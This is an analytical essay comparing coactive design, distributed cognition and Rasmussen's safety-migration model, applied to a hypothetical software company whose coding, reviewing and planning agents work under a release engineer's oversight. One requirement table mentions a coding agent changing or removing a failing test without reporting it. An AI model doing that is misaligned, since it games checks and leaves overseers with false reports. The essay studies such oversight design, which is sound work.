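*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for finding those dependencies. It defines a capacity as everything a party needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A party that lacks a required capacity is dependent. Dependence is hard when the work can't proceed without help, and soft when the party could manage but a warning, a progress report or an offer of help would improve the result. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft interdependence well separates great teams from good ones, but they give no data for this.

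Help can create new needs. A guide dog gives a blind person a way to avoid obstacles, but the person then has to tell the dog where to go. The method therefore runs in a loop.

The designer first breaks the task into small parts and lists the capacities that each part requires, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding or acting. The next step is to list the possible arrangements, with one party as the performer and the others in support, and then to change the performer and list them again. The designer rates everyone in each arrangement with one of four colours, which mean different things for performers and supporters:

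| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Provides help that the performer must have |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The colours show which paths through the task are workable. An orange performer needs a supporter to supply what is missing. A yellow performer can work alone but may fail, so the designer looks for a supporter to make the result more reliable. If every supporter is red, the performer has to succeed alone, and the designer should focus on making that performer reliable.

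The designer then chooses which relationships to support and derives three kinds of requirement from them. Observability is whether others can see a party's state and what it knows about the work. Predictability is whether they can anticipate its actions well enough to rely on them. Directability is whether they can influence what it does. The designer aims for enough of each to support the chosen relationships, since too much information can do as much harm as too little.

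Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a mobile robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but couldn't reliably tell whether an obstacle was passable. A person could often tell from a picture. The person therefore had to see the obstacle (observability), the robot had to ask for help before proceeding when it was unsure (predictability), and the answer had to change the robot's behaviour (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld device that displayed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided by itself.

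Finally, the designer builds such a mechanism and checks how it affects the other relationships. Coactive design extends Fong's model by also treating the person as a full participant, so the machine can support the person's perception, planning or action, and the person can support the machine's.

### Does this failed test matter?

Suppose the software company has an old automated test that creates a customer with two billing addresses and checks that each address gets the right invoice. The new invoice feature fails this test. Someone has to decide whether the code is wrong or the test is out of date.

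Dealing with the failure requires four capacities: noticing it, reproducing it, finding the code that caused it and judging whether it matters. The agents can do the first three reliably. The table covers only the judgment. Each row is one arrangement, and the ratings are invented but plausible.

| Who judges the failure | Own capacity | Coding agent's support | Reviewing agent's support | Release engineer's support |
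|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Yellow: knows the code, but is judging its own work | n/a | Yellow: gives a second reading | Yellow: knows which faults have hurt customers before |
| Reviewing agent | Yellow: compares the code with the plan, but the plan may be wrong | Yellow: explains the change | n/a | Yellow: knows which faults have hurt customers before |
| Release engineer | Orange: knows the risks, but hasn't read the code | Orange: has to explain what the code does | Yellow: checks that explanation | n/a |

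No performer is green, so the company shouldn't let any of the three decide alone. It chooses the second arrangement, in which the reviewing agent judges the failure and the other two support it. That choice leads to requirements for each party:

| Party | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Shows the failed test, the code involved and any assumption behind calling the failure harmless | Never changes or removes a failing test without reporting it | Repeats the test or revises the code when the reviewing agent or the engineer asks |
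| Reviewing agent | Shows the engineer every failure it has dismissed, with the reason | Always refers a failure to her if the reason depends on a claim about customers | Returns the code when she overrules it |
| Release engineer | Shows whether she is available and which failures she has looked at | Answers within an agreed time, and the change waits until she does | Lets the reviewing agent interrupt her for a referred failure |

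The engineer must also show whether she has looked at the failure. An automation level would specify only that she must approve the release.

With these rules, the coding agent reports that it considers the test outdated because the plan gives each customer one address. That is a claim about customers, so the reviewing agent refers the failure to the engineer, who may not know whether it is true either. A designer who looks for someone who does know will find the product manager and add a column for her to the ratings table. The company then needs a new link from the reviewing agent to the product manager. As with Fong's robot, a yes-or-no question is enough: "Can a customer have more than one billing address?"

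In the previous section, rating each stage led to a different remedy, which was to have the product manager approve the whole plan before anyone writes code. That could stop the mistake earlier, but only if she notices one assumption in a long document. Asking her about the failed test shows her the assumption directly, but this requires someone to have written the test. The company could do both, but it should limit the questions. If 40 tests fail in a day and the agents ask her about every one, she will soon stop reading the questions.

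### A simulated robot picks up a hose

The main evidence for the method comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013 as the first phase of a competition for robots that could help after disasters. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, attach a hose to a spigot and turn on a valve, and drive a car. Each task had five versions, and teams had 30 minutes for each attempt and a connection delay of at least half a second. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Johnson and colleagues competed for IHMC and built their system with coactive design.

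IHMC won with 52 of 60 points, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39. Each team's robot fell 12 times. Johnson and colleagues, whose runs were far from flawless, attribute their score to recovering from trouble. DARPA had limited the bandwidth to encourage autonomous robots, but IHMC accepted a penalty for using more to keep the operator involved.

The hose task shows how the table shaped the design. Recognizing the hose was easy for the operator and hard for software, so the team left recognition to the operator, who placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model of the scene. The robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to stand. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose drifted too, so the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back into place. Operators made 34 such corrections over the five runs.

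The team also tried to automate the grasp with a recorded script. This failed repeatedly because, as the table indicated, the robot couldn't verify its own grasp and the script had removed the operator's chance to do so. The team first let the operator step through the script and see each coming action. Any failure still meant starting again, so the team then let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the contest, the five hose runs used 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention, 8 failed to achieve their purpose, and the operator recovered from all 8 failures.

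These figures support the claim that an operator who can see and redirect a robot is valuable. They are weaker evidence for the method that produced the interface, because the contest compared whole teams, which also differed in their programmers and walking software. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have developed the same features without coactive design. They use the table to explain the script's failures but don't say whether anyone had seen that warning in it before the script failed.

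The group had also run experiments in a simulated blocks world, where people worked with software agents of increasing autonomy. The 2014 paper cites that 2012 work to show that design choices affect performance, but it doesn't report the figures. Such a result supports the warning that more autonomy has side effects, but it doesn't establish that interdependence tables predict those effects better than another method would.

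Johnson and colleagues make a stronger claim in their 2011 paper, that interdependence has "a great deal of predictive power". Their example is a machine that stops waiting for a request before it selects an action. They predict that the person loses control over when selection begins and can no longer see the options. Both predictions are sensible, but they are about how the work is arranged, not how many errors occur or how much time is lost. A direct test would give the same new system to two groups of designers, one using levels of automation and the other using interdependence tables, and count how many of the later failures each group foresaw. Neither the 2011 nor the 2014 paper reports such a test.

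### From two parties to eight

IHMC defined its team for the contest as one robot and one operator, so the best-documented success of coactive design has the same unit of analysis as the ten-level scale.

The tables grow with the square of the number of parties. With two parties, the designer considers each as a performer with the other as its supporter, which takes 2 × 2 = 4 ratings for every capacity. The software company's eight parties require 8 × 8 = 64. If the whole function requires 50 capacities, the designer makes 3,200 ratings instead of 200, and then has to derive requirements from them.

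A partial answer is to let each column stand for a role. The three coding agents can then share one column, which leaves six roles and 36 ratings per capacity. But a shared column hides what the coding agents need from each other, such as notice that another agent is editing the same file. Johnson and colleagues also argue that the analysis helps designers focus on the relationships likely to bring the greatest benefits. That is reasonable once the table exists, but someone must first judge which parts of a large function deserve one.

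When the release engineer from the previous section relies on the reviewing agent's summary, her check adds nothing to the agent's, and 20 faulty changes per 1,000 go live instead of 4. Coactive design covers this relation because it rates her capacity to support this particular performer. A careful designer would therefore colour her red, though one who tested her alone would colour her yellow. The observability step offers a second chance to find the mistake, since the designer has to ask what she sees and from whom. The method can thus lead a designer to the shared summary, which levels of automation can't do, but the company would still have to measure how often the two checks miss the same faults, because the colours don't give that rate.

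Parts of a distributed function also fall outside the theory. Klein and colleagues count an activity as joint only if the parties depend on each other, and they exclude army units that carry out related missions on a schedule without further interaction. The on-call engineer depends heavily on the work the coding agents did on Tuesday, but that work didn't depend on her. A designer can include her, for instance by requiring the agents to leave notes for whoever has to repair the code. But the method starts with a list of team members, which can easily omit people who may never communicate.

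Published examples of coactive design applied to groups of AI agents are hard to find, even in 2026, but research on requirements for human-robot teams has continued. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, and sorted them into 6 categories and 21 subcategories. Of 448 requirements from a second collection, 412 fit these categories. Designers can check their own requirements against the list, which could save some of the work of filling in tables. Mavridou and colleagues still describe the existing requirements as fragmented, and they left out sources that were only about shared goals among software agents. Their list can help the software company with the reviewing agent and the release engineer, but it was not made for the 10 pairs in which both parties are agents.

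## The case for studying the work group instead of the operator

While coactive design starts from a list of tasks and team members, Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, started by watching a team at work. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how crews on US Navy ships found their position near land. Hutchins went aboard to study how individuals think outside the laboratory, and realized only after his first study period at sea how much of the thinking the crew divided among its members. His approach, distributed cognition, treats a group of people and their instruments as one unit of analysis. An analyst follows information through that unit and records who or what holds it, how it changes form and where someone could notice a mistake.

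### One position fix

Before satellite navigation, a navy ship close to shore needed a new position on its chart every few minutes. One navigator could find a position alone, but not that quickly, so the navy split the job among about five people.

The quartermaster of the watch, who runs the team, chooses three landmarks on the chart. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight them through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale. On a signal, they read each landmark's bearing, its compass direction from the ship, and report it by telephone to a recorder on the bridge. The recorder logs each bearing and repeats it aloud. A plotter beside the recorder draws a line on the chart through each landmark along its bearing, and the ship should be where the lines meet. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes Hutchins's view that each step is trivial for the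 person who does it, but all the steps in the right order compute the ship's position.

The bearing changes form along the way, and each form offers a different chance to catch an error:

| Where the bearing is | What happens to it | What could expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the alidade | The bearing taker lines up a hairline with the landmark and reads the number | A second look |
| Telephone circuit | The bearing taker says the number, which lasts only as long as the sound | The recorder repeats it aloud |
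| Bearing log | The recorder writes it down | A comparison with earlier bearings of the same landmark |
| Chart | The plotter turns it into a line | The third line misses the point where the first two cross |
| Chart, with the planned course | The plotter predicts the next position from the ship's heading and speed | The next fix is far from the prediction |

Two lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere, so two bearings give a position even if one of them is wrong. A third bearing can reveal the error. Suppose a bearing taker, who can't see the chart, misreads the direction of a landmark three nautical miles away by 2 degrees. Near the ship, the line shifts by 3 × tan 2° ≈ 0.105 nautical miles, or about 190 metres. With three landmarks, the lines then form a triangle instead of meeting at a point, and the plotter can see that something is wrong, though not which bearing is off.

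Hutchins's central claim is that groups have cognitive properties that depend on how they are organized and are "not predictable from a knowledge of the properties of the individuals". Memory and error detection are two such properties. Someone who knew the members and how they pass information to each other might predict everything the group does, but testing the members one at a time isn't enough to work out which errors the group will catch. If the same sailors use two landmarks instead of three, they all read, write and draw as well as before, but the team can no longer detect a misread bearing. Similarly, the individual error rates of the software company's two checks weren't enough to work out how many faults got past both.

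### How a cockpit remembers a number

An airliner slows in stages before it lands. To keep flying at low speed, it extends slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and back edges of the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight, and a crew that gets these speeds wrong can crash. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins traces these speeds through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80.

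About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the crew is not yet busy, the pilot not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and finds the matching card in a booklet. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot props the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides small markers called speed bugs to those speeds on the rim of an airspeed dial. During the approach, neither pilot has to recall the speeds. The pilot flying sees the needle approach a marker and calls for the next setting, and the pilot not flying moves the flap handle.

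The speeds stay in the booklet for the life of the aircraft, on the markers for one approach, and in the pilots' memory for an unknown length of time. Hutchins concludes that the markers let the pilots judge whether a needle is near a mark, so the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds even though the pilots' own memory is no better. The markers stay in place through an interruption that would make a pilot forget a number.

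The arrangement also has several checks that catch different mistakes. If one pilot sets a marker wrongly, the markers on the two dials don't match. If the pilot not flying picks the wrong card, both dials are marked with the same wrong speeds, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. But the card also shows the weight it applies to, and it normally hangs a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can check that the weights match.

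Nobody designed every part of the way pilots monitor airspeed. An orange marker on the airspeed indicator, about ten knots wide at its base, shows the target speed. The pilot not flying has to call out any deviation of more than five knots, and can check this without arithmetic by seeing whether the needle points to any part of the marker. The engineer who wrote the specification for this instrument in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that it doesn't state the width of the base. A new display could therefore meet the whole specification and still prevent pilots from using this method.

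Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. He calls his account "somewhat stylized", and it contains no error rates. An airline could use it to understand how the checks fit together, but not to work out how many mistakes each one catches.

### A check that nobody listed

The flap handle is the most useful case for judging levels of automation. One pilot calls for a setting and the other moves the handle. Hutchins thinks the airlines originally divided the work this way so that the pilot flying could keep both hands on the controls, because the nose tends to pitch up or down as the flaps move. As a side effect, the second pilot can check that the speed suits the setting before moving the handle.

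Suppose a designer has a computer move the flap handle when the first pilot calls for it. The pilot's hands stay on the controls, and the flaps respond sooner. A four-stage profile would show more automation in carrying out the action and no change in who decides, but it would not show that a second person has stopped checking the speed. The computer could also check the speed, perhaps more reliably than a pilot, but the designer has to know that the second pilot was doing so.

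The same thing can happen at the software company. Suppose a lead developer used to split each request among the coding agents, and his job description listed only that task. To do it he had to picture the customers, so he often asked the product manager questions like "which of their addresses do you mean?" The company then replaced him with the planning agent, which splits requests faster and just as sensibly. When a request has a gap, the agent fills it with an assumption.

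With the planning agent, 20 faulty changes per 1,000 get past the reviewing agent. Suppose 10 of these come from wrong assumptions about customers, and the lead developer's questions would have prevented 8 of them. Then only 12 per 1,000 got past review when he did the planning. The reviewing agent works as well as it did before, and every task is still on the list.

On the ten-level scale, the planning decision has moved from level 1 to level 8. That should prompt a careful designer to ask what the lead developer contributed, so the scale is of some help. But the designer would look at the developer's listed task and find that the planning agent does it well. The company could also have lost the check by hiring a new lead developer who didn't like asking questions, and no level would have changed.

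### When more communication makes a group worse

After a loss like this, a manager might want everyone to talk to everyone. Hutchins tested that idea in a computer simulation of groups that have to interpret a situation. *Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction* (2020), a blog's extract from the book, describes an interpretation as a set of hypotheses, some of which support each other while others exclude each other. Evidence bears directly on only some of them. A good interpretation is consistent and fits the evidence. If invoices go to the wrong addresses, for example, the on-call engineer may suspect the new feature or a mistake in the customer records. A report that the problem started after the last release supports the first hypothesis and makes the second less likely.

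In Hutchins's simulation, each group member is a small network that looks for an interpretation of the evidence it receives. A network that already leans toward one interpretation tends to stay with it, which gives it a confirmation bias. The interpretation it reaches depends on how its hypotheses are linked, what evidence it receives and its starting state. Hutchins let the networks influence one another and restarted the same community several times, making the members more persuasive each time. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020) recounts that they rushed in clusters to the available interpretations and then hardly responded to new evidence. Hutchins infers that a group of fully connected minds would be more prone to confirmation bias than any one of its members.

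Isolating the members doesn't solve the problem. Networks that don't communicate reach different interpretations, so together they explore more possibilities. But *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020) points out that if one network has the authority to decide and receives nothing from the others, their search is wasted.

A calculation much simpler than Hutchins's model shows that the timing of communication also matters. Suppose three people each judge a change correctly 80% of the time, independently. If they write down their verdicts before they talk and then follow the majority, they are right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If the first one speaks at once and the other two adopt that verdict, the probability is only 0.8. The group's error rate almost doubles, from 10.4% to 20%, although its members are equally able in both cases.

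The simulation is weak evidence about real crews. Hutchins supports it with a 1982 study by Buckhout, in which groups of witnesses described a suspect more completely than individuals did but added significantly more incorrect details. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is harsher, writing in *Naval Collective Intelligence* (1998), a review of Hutchins's book, that the networks do nothing for the argument. But they do show that a change in communication alone can make a group more stubborn. Observing one navy crew could not establish this, because a fieldworker can't restart the crew with the same people in the same state of mind.

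### The same agents in different organizations

Researchers can restart AI agents, and they have begun to vary how the agents are organized. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, had teams of up to 50 agents control firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters in a simulated wildfire. Manager agents direct the others. Some assign work that can be done in parallel, such as searching different areas, and others divide a mission into phases that must happen in order, such as finding the fire before flying in a crew.

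The most informative comparison keeps the missions, the workers and the language models the same and changes who designs the hierarchy of managers. Each design went through 25 missions with eight language models and five random starting conditions, for a total of 1,000 runs per design.

| Who designed the hierarchy | Successful runs | Runs that failed mainly because of badly assigned tasks |
|---|---|---|
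| A human expert | 53.1% | 8.4% |
| A language model, with a second model criticizing its drafts | 42.2% | 21.0% |
| A language model alone | 35.2% | 29.6% |

Reorganizing the same workers thus changed the success rate by 18 percentage points. Language models working alone tended to add managers and layers that the mission didn't need. The last column is less reliable than the success rates, because a language model read the message histories and assigned each failure a cause. Ji and colleagues also report that four earlier multi-agent systems succeeded in 6.9% to 13.5% of runs. Those systems differ in more than their organization, including how the agents plan and communicate, so this larger gap is weaker evidence for Hutchins's claim than the 18-point difference.

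*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) compares seven forms of organization on 8,000 synthetic office tasks. Relative to a single agent, a committee that debates in free text lowered the chance of success by 24 percentage points, and a hierarchy lowered it by about 12. A "blackboard", a shared record of the task and the evidence, raised it by about 19. These figures depend partly on Liu's assumptions, because the model sets how difficult tightly linked or ambiguous work is to coordinate.

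Liu also ran real language models on software repair, legal review and other tasks, with less clear results. With three small commercial models, a single agent succeeded in all 12 runs and a pipeline of planner, solver, reviewer and synthesizer succeeded in 10. With two weaker open models, the single agent succeeded in 4 of 8 runs and the pipeline in 5. Differences of one or two runs are too small to show which arrangement is better. At most they suggest that a strong model gains little from extra handoffs on easy tasks.

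According to Liu, the analogy with human groups fails in several places. A human reviewer belongs to a profession, has a reputation and can feel responsible for a mistake. A reviewing agent reviews because its instructions, tools and permissions lead it to, and anyone can copy or reset it. A committee of agents may also produce several phrasings of one opinion, without the different experiences that people can bring to a problem. In Liu's simulation of free-text debate, a single agent with no one to debate did better than any larger group tested.

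Hutchins's model helps explain why. His networks explored different interpretations because they differed in their internal links, their evidence or their starting points. If the planning, coding and reviewing agents all run on the same language model, their internal links are much alike. Their instructions give them different starting points, but they have nearly the same evidence because they share a plan. Running the reviewing agent on another model would probably make it more independent than telling it to be critical would.

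### Whether a group thinks, and where it ends

Hutchins writes that a group remembers, and he means it literally. Blomberg separates the claim that a crew and its instruments compute something from the claim that they have a form of agency, and finds the second contentious. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accept that such a system computes, but hold that cognition happens to occur only in brains. Shalizi argues that the chart is an external aid for the quartermaster, not an internal representation for the ship. In his view, everything Hutchins observed also fits the standard theory, as a case of individuals solving problems in an unusual environment.

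The critics may well be right about the word "memory", and a designer loses nothing by dropping it. The objection to levels requires only that what a group catches depends on how its members and instruments are arranged. Robert Rupert, another critic, points out that one can study a person together with their surroundings without claiming that the surroundings think. The lead developer was part of the product manager's surroundings, and his questions made her say what she had left out. Removing him removes that check, whichever theory is right.

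Deciding where the group ends is harder. On Blomberg's reading, Hutchins draws the boundary where interaction becomes much less dense, and the boundary moves as the task changes. This can leave out people who matter. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on a mariners' forum, someone who had seen navigation teams on navy ships from 1972 to 1987 said that a second team plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup. That team may catch a serious mistake by the bridge even if the two rarely talk.

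Hutchins and his colleagues James Hollan and David Kirsh elsewhere offer a better rule, to include whatever contributes to the function. For the invoice feature, that means anyone who can change the result or notice that it is wrong. People must still agree on what the function is. Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi note that the approach suits highly structured systems with an overall goal. A company whose departments want different things from a release may not have such a goal.

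Designers have a more practical complaint, that these analyses don't show them what to build. According to the textbook chapter *Distributed Cognition*, an analysis typically produces a description of events and of how information moves through the system. Hutchins's best-known analysis covers a single task on a couple of ships. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins responds by comparing instruments and procedures that work well on flight decks with others that cause persistent problems, and deriving design principles from the differences. His group based a prototype autopilot display on one of these principles, that differences in meaning should be easy to see, and compared the prototype with the Boeing 747-400's interface in a NASA simulator. That principle helps with designing displays, but it is far from a rule for dividing work among eight parties.

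For the software company, the field study is more useful if it happens before the company replaces anyone. Someone follows ten or twenty requests from the product manager to the customer and writes down every question, correction and second look, including those that appear in no job description. The company then decides which of these the new arrangement has to keep, and plants a few known mistakes to test whether it does. The company can log all of the agents' messages and tool calls, but the lead developer asks his questions aloud, so the company has to record them before he leaves.

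## The case for watching how organizations move toward their safety limits

A field study records how people work while someone is watching them, but a year later they may work quite differently, although nobody has announced a change. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that gradual changes of this kind explain many large accidents better than individual mistakes do. To study these changes he needed to look beyond a single crew, so he included everyone who influences a dangerous job, from the workers who do it to the politicians who pass laws about it.

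### Six layers

Rasmussen's own research had moved up through this system over several decades. He began with safety systems for process plants, learned from accident records that he also had to understand the operators, and went on to managers and then to the law. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, arranges all of them in one diagram, with decisions passing down and information passing up:

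| Layer | Passes down | Passes up |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Safety reviews and accident analyses |
| Company | Company policy | Incident reports |
| Management | Plans | Operations reviews |
| Staff | Actions | Logs and work reports |
| The work itself | | Observations and data |

Each layer has to interpret what it receives. A law sets general aims, a regulator turns them into rules for certain workplaces, and a company fits the rules to its own equipment. Technology also changes faster than management, and management faster than legislation. Regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, and by then a company may have replaced the equipment.

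A different academic discipline usually studies each layer of the system. Rasmussen found these disciplines' models useful for designing tools for individual decision makers, but not for analysing the whole system. People often adapted to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled its benefit.

Rasmussen also doubted that written procedures describe how people actually work. Each instruction covers one task in isolation, but staff do several tasks at once, so they almost never follow it to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by following the rules exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did. Rasmussen wanted to explain how normal practice had come to differ from the rules.

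### Three limits and two pressures

Any job leaves people some freedom in how they do it. Rasmussen pictures the possible ways of working as a space with three limits. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives the staff more work than they can accept, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

People constantly try small variations within this space, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules. But management pushes for lower costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move practice gradually toward the safety limit, which Rasmussen calls migration.

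Staff notice saved time the same day, and managers soon notice saved money. The safety limit is harder to see, partly because hazardous plants have several layers of protection. If someone skips one check, the others usually prevent any harm, so the shortcut appears safe. Whether it is safe depends on which checks people in other departments have skipped. According to Rasmussen, such protections tend to decay together when cost pressure dominates, until an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour sets off an accident.

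### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open. The official summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the death toll at 193. Rasmussen drew a tree of causes that reaches much further back than the crew members who should have closed or checked the doors.

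Some of these causes affected the ship's stability. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Others affected how the crew docked. Operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais and required a different docking procedure. The managers also issued the standing orders and put the crew under time pressure, and unsafe shortcuts became part of how the crew worked.

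Rasmussen argues that each of these decision makers was trying to cut costs in their own part of the business, and that none of them could see the combined effect. A manager who assigns ferries to routes has to think about timetables and berths, and has little reason to ask how much the trucks weigh or whether someone has changed the crew's shifts.

The tree shows how decisions in separate departments can combine, but not how much each contributed. A ferry with open bow doors might have capsized even with lighter trucks and fewer passengers. The tree also shows little about migration, because it covers the conditions that came together on one day, not how each had changed over the preceding years. Rasmussen relies on court reports for the broader claim that Zeebrugge, like Bhopal and Chernobyl, followed a systematic migration under cost pressure.

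### The AcciMap

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung later placed such causes on the layers of the system in a diagram they called an AcciMap. The example in the 1997 paper is a truck accident that spilled oil into a drinking water supply. The lowest layer holds the surroundings, such as the snow, the narrow road and a boulder beside it. The layer above holds the events, in which the truck goes too fast, leaves the road and ruptures its tank. The next layers hold the company's transport schedules and the local authority's road maintenance. National transport policy and the rules for dangerous goods are at the top. Lines connect each decision to its effects further down.

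An analyst uses the map to find people whose routine decisions shaped the accident. The analyst then asks what each person was trying to achieve, what they knew about the actual state of the work, whether they could have controlled it, and whether they were committed to doing so. Rasmussen considered this a control problem, and the engineer Nancy Leveson later developed that idea into a method for mapping control structures.

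### Three small changes to the release process

Suppose the software company starts with a fairly careful process. The release engineer approves every change at level 5. She reads the code for half the changes and relies on the reviewing agent's summary, which lists the assumptions in the plan, for the other half. As before, 20 faulty changes per 1,000 get past the reviewing agent. She misses 20% of the faults when she reads the code and 60% when she reads only the summary, so 2 + 6 = 8 faulty changes per 1,000 go live. The on-call engineer can repair 15 per 1,000 before complaints accumulate.

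Over the next few months, three people each change one thing. The product manager asks for releases in batches of ten, so that customers see fewer updates. When a batch fails, the on-call engineer has to find the faulty change among the ten, so she can now repair only 10 per 1,000. The developer who maintains the reviewing agent shortens its summaries, which people had found tedious, and drops the list of assumptions. Without that list, the release engineer misses every fault in the changes whose code she doesn't read. She also has more changes to approve, so she reads the code of one in ten instead of one in two.

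| Practice | Faulty changes that go live, per 1,000 | Faulty changes the on-call engineer can repair, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 15 |
| Larger batches | 8 | 10 |
| Shorter summaries | 12 | 15 |
| Less code reading | 11.2 | 15 |
| Larger batches and shorter summaries | 12 | 10 |
| Larger batches and less code reading | 11.2 | 10 |
| Shorter summaries and less code reading | 18.4 | 15 |
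| All three | 18.4 | 10 |

The company stays within its limit after any one of these changes but exceeds it after any two. The developer who shortens the summaries can't tell whether the company will exceed the limit unless he knows how much code the release engineer reads and how large the batches are.

The release step is at level 5 in every row because nothing goes live without her approval. A designer who made monthly ratings of the work she actually did would notice that software was gathering more of her information. But the written procedure still allows her to read any code she likes, so its stated levels remain correct. An AcciMap of the eventual failure would include the product manager and the developer, although neither was involved in the release that failed.

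### Making the limit visible

Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. When an organization widens its safety margin, people may use up the extra room, as some drivers did when their cars got anti-lock brakes. A safety campaign counters cost pressure only for as long as it continues. He preferred to identify the limit, make it visible to the people near it and let them practise coping there. This might even improve efficiency, since working close to a known limit may be safer than keeping a wide margin that shrinks unnoticed.

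The software company could plant 50 faulty changes a month, pull them before they reach customers and count how many pass both checks. At the start, 4 of the 50 (8%) would get through. With shorter summaries and less code reading, about 9 would, and the company should notice that difference fairly soon. But if only the code reading had declined, it would expect between 5 and 6, and chance can easily produce a gap that small. Migration proceeds by small steps like this one, which are the hardest to detect in a monthly test.

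Even a visible warning may not prevent an accident. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. For years engineers had documented erosion of the rubber seals in its booster rockets, and each safe flight made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that the cold might make the seals fail, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch and managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues therefore want organizations to answer safety objections in writing and to send them up through a chain of command that isn't under pressure to deliver.

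They argue that AI developers face the same dynamics: competitive pressure, false confidence from earlier successes, safety information that doesn't reach decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight. Their main historical cases are the Challenger shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They acknowledge that these cases show how the dynamics work but not how often they end in failure.

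### Limits drawn afterwards and margins that hold

Rasmussen's evidence has the same weakness. An investigator who starts from a capsized ferry will find decisions that saved money and removed some protection. But companies make such decisions all the time, and their ferries usually arrive safely. Without a comparison with companies that had no accident, the investigator will find it hard to tell whether the decisions were unusual. The investigator also knows where the limit was, though perhaps nobody could have worked it out beforehand.

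In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) argue that risk management can no longer rely on responses to past accidents. Engineers can often calculate in advance the conditions for safe operation of power and process plants, but Rasmussen conceded that doing this for less structured work was still a research problem. Software is probably in between, since a company can measure how many faults it can repair but may not foresee the one that sends every customer the wrong bill.

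Some organizations keep their safety margin for years. Rasmussen cites researchers at Berkeley who went on long missions with the crews of US aircraft carriers. The crews switched between a formal hierarchy, an arrangement for fast operations and another for emergencies. During fast operations their duties overlapped heavily, which protected them against errors. The researchers concluded that the navy's rapid staff turnover, which they had expected to do harm, helped the crews keep learning.

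These crews don't refute the model, because Rasmussen says only that migration is very likely under strong pressure, and an organization can push back. *Going Solid*, an article that applies his model to patient safety, likewise allows for stability when practice moves only a little. But this makes the theory harder to test, because either drift or stability can be explained afterward by some mix of pressures and counterpressures. A fair test would require naming the pressures and the limit in advance and predicting what will change, for example that the share of code the release engineer reads will fall by half within a year.

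### Attempts to measure migration

In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) tries to measure drift in software while it runs. His main example is retries. A program whose request to another fails can try again, which rescues some requests but adds load. In each of two test runs, a service made 100 first attempts and 20 retries, so retries were 16.7% of all attempts (20/120), below the permitted 50%. That share had just fallen in one run and risen in the other, so someone who saw only the current figure couldn't tell the runs apart.

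If *ρ* is the permitted share and *r* the actual one, the margin is *m* = *ρ* − *r*, and it changes by

Δ*m* = Δ*ρ* − Δ*r*.

A margin can therefore shrink because practice has moved or because the limit has. At the software company, larger batches lower the limit by 5 faulty changes per 1,000, and the other two changes raise the number that go live by 10.4. Together they turn a margin of 7 into a shortfall of 8.4.

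Krasnovsky has so far used scripted faults and administrator-set limits, and he has not shown that crossing those limits leads to a service failure. His method also leaves out the pressures on the organization. It could warn engineers that retries are increasing, but not that the release engineer has stopped reading code.

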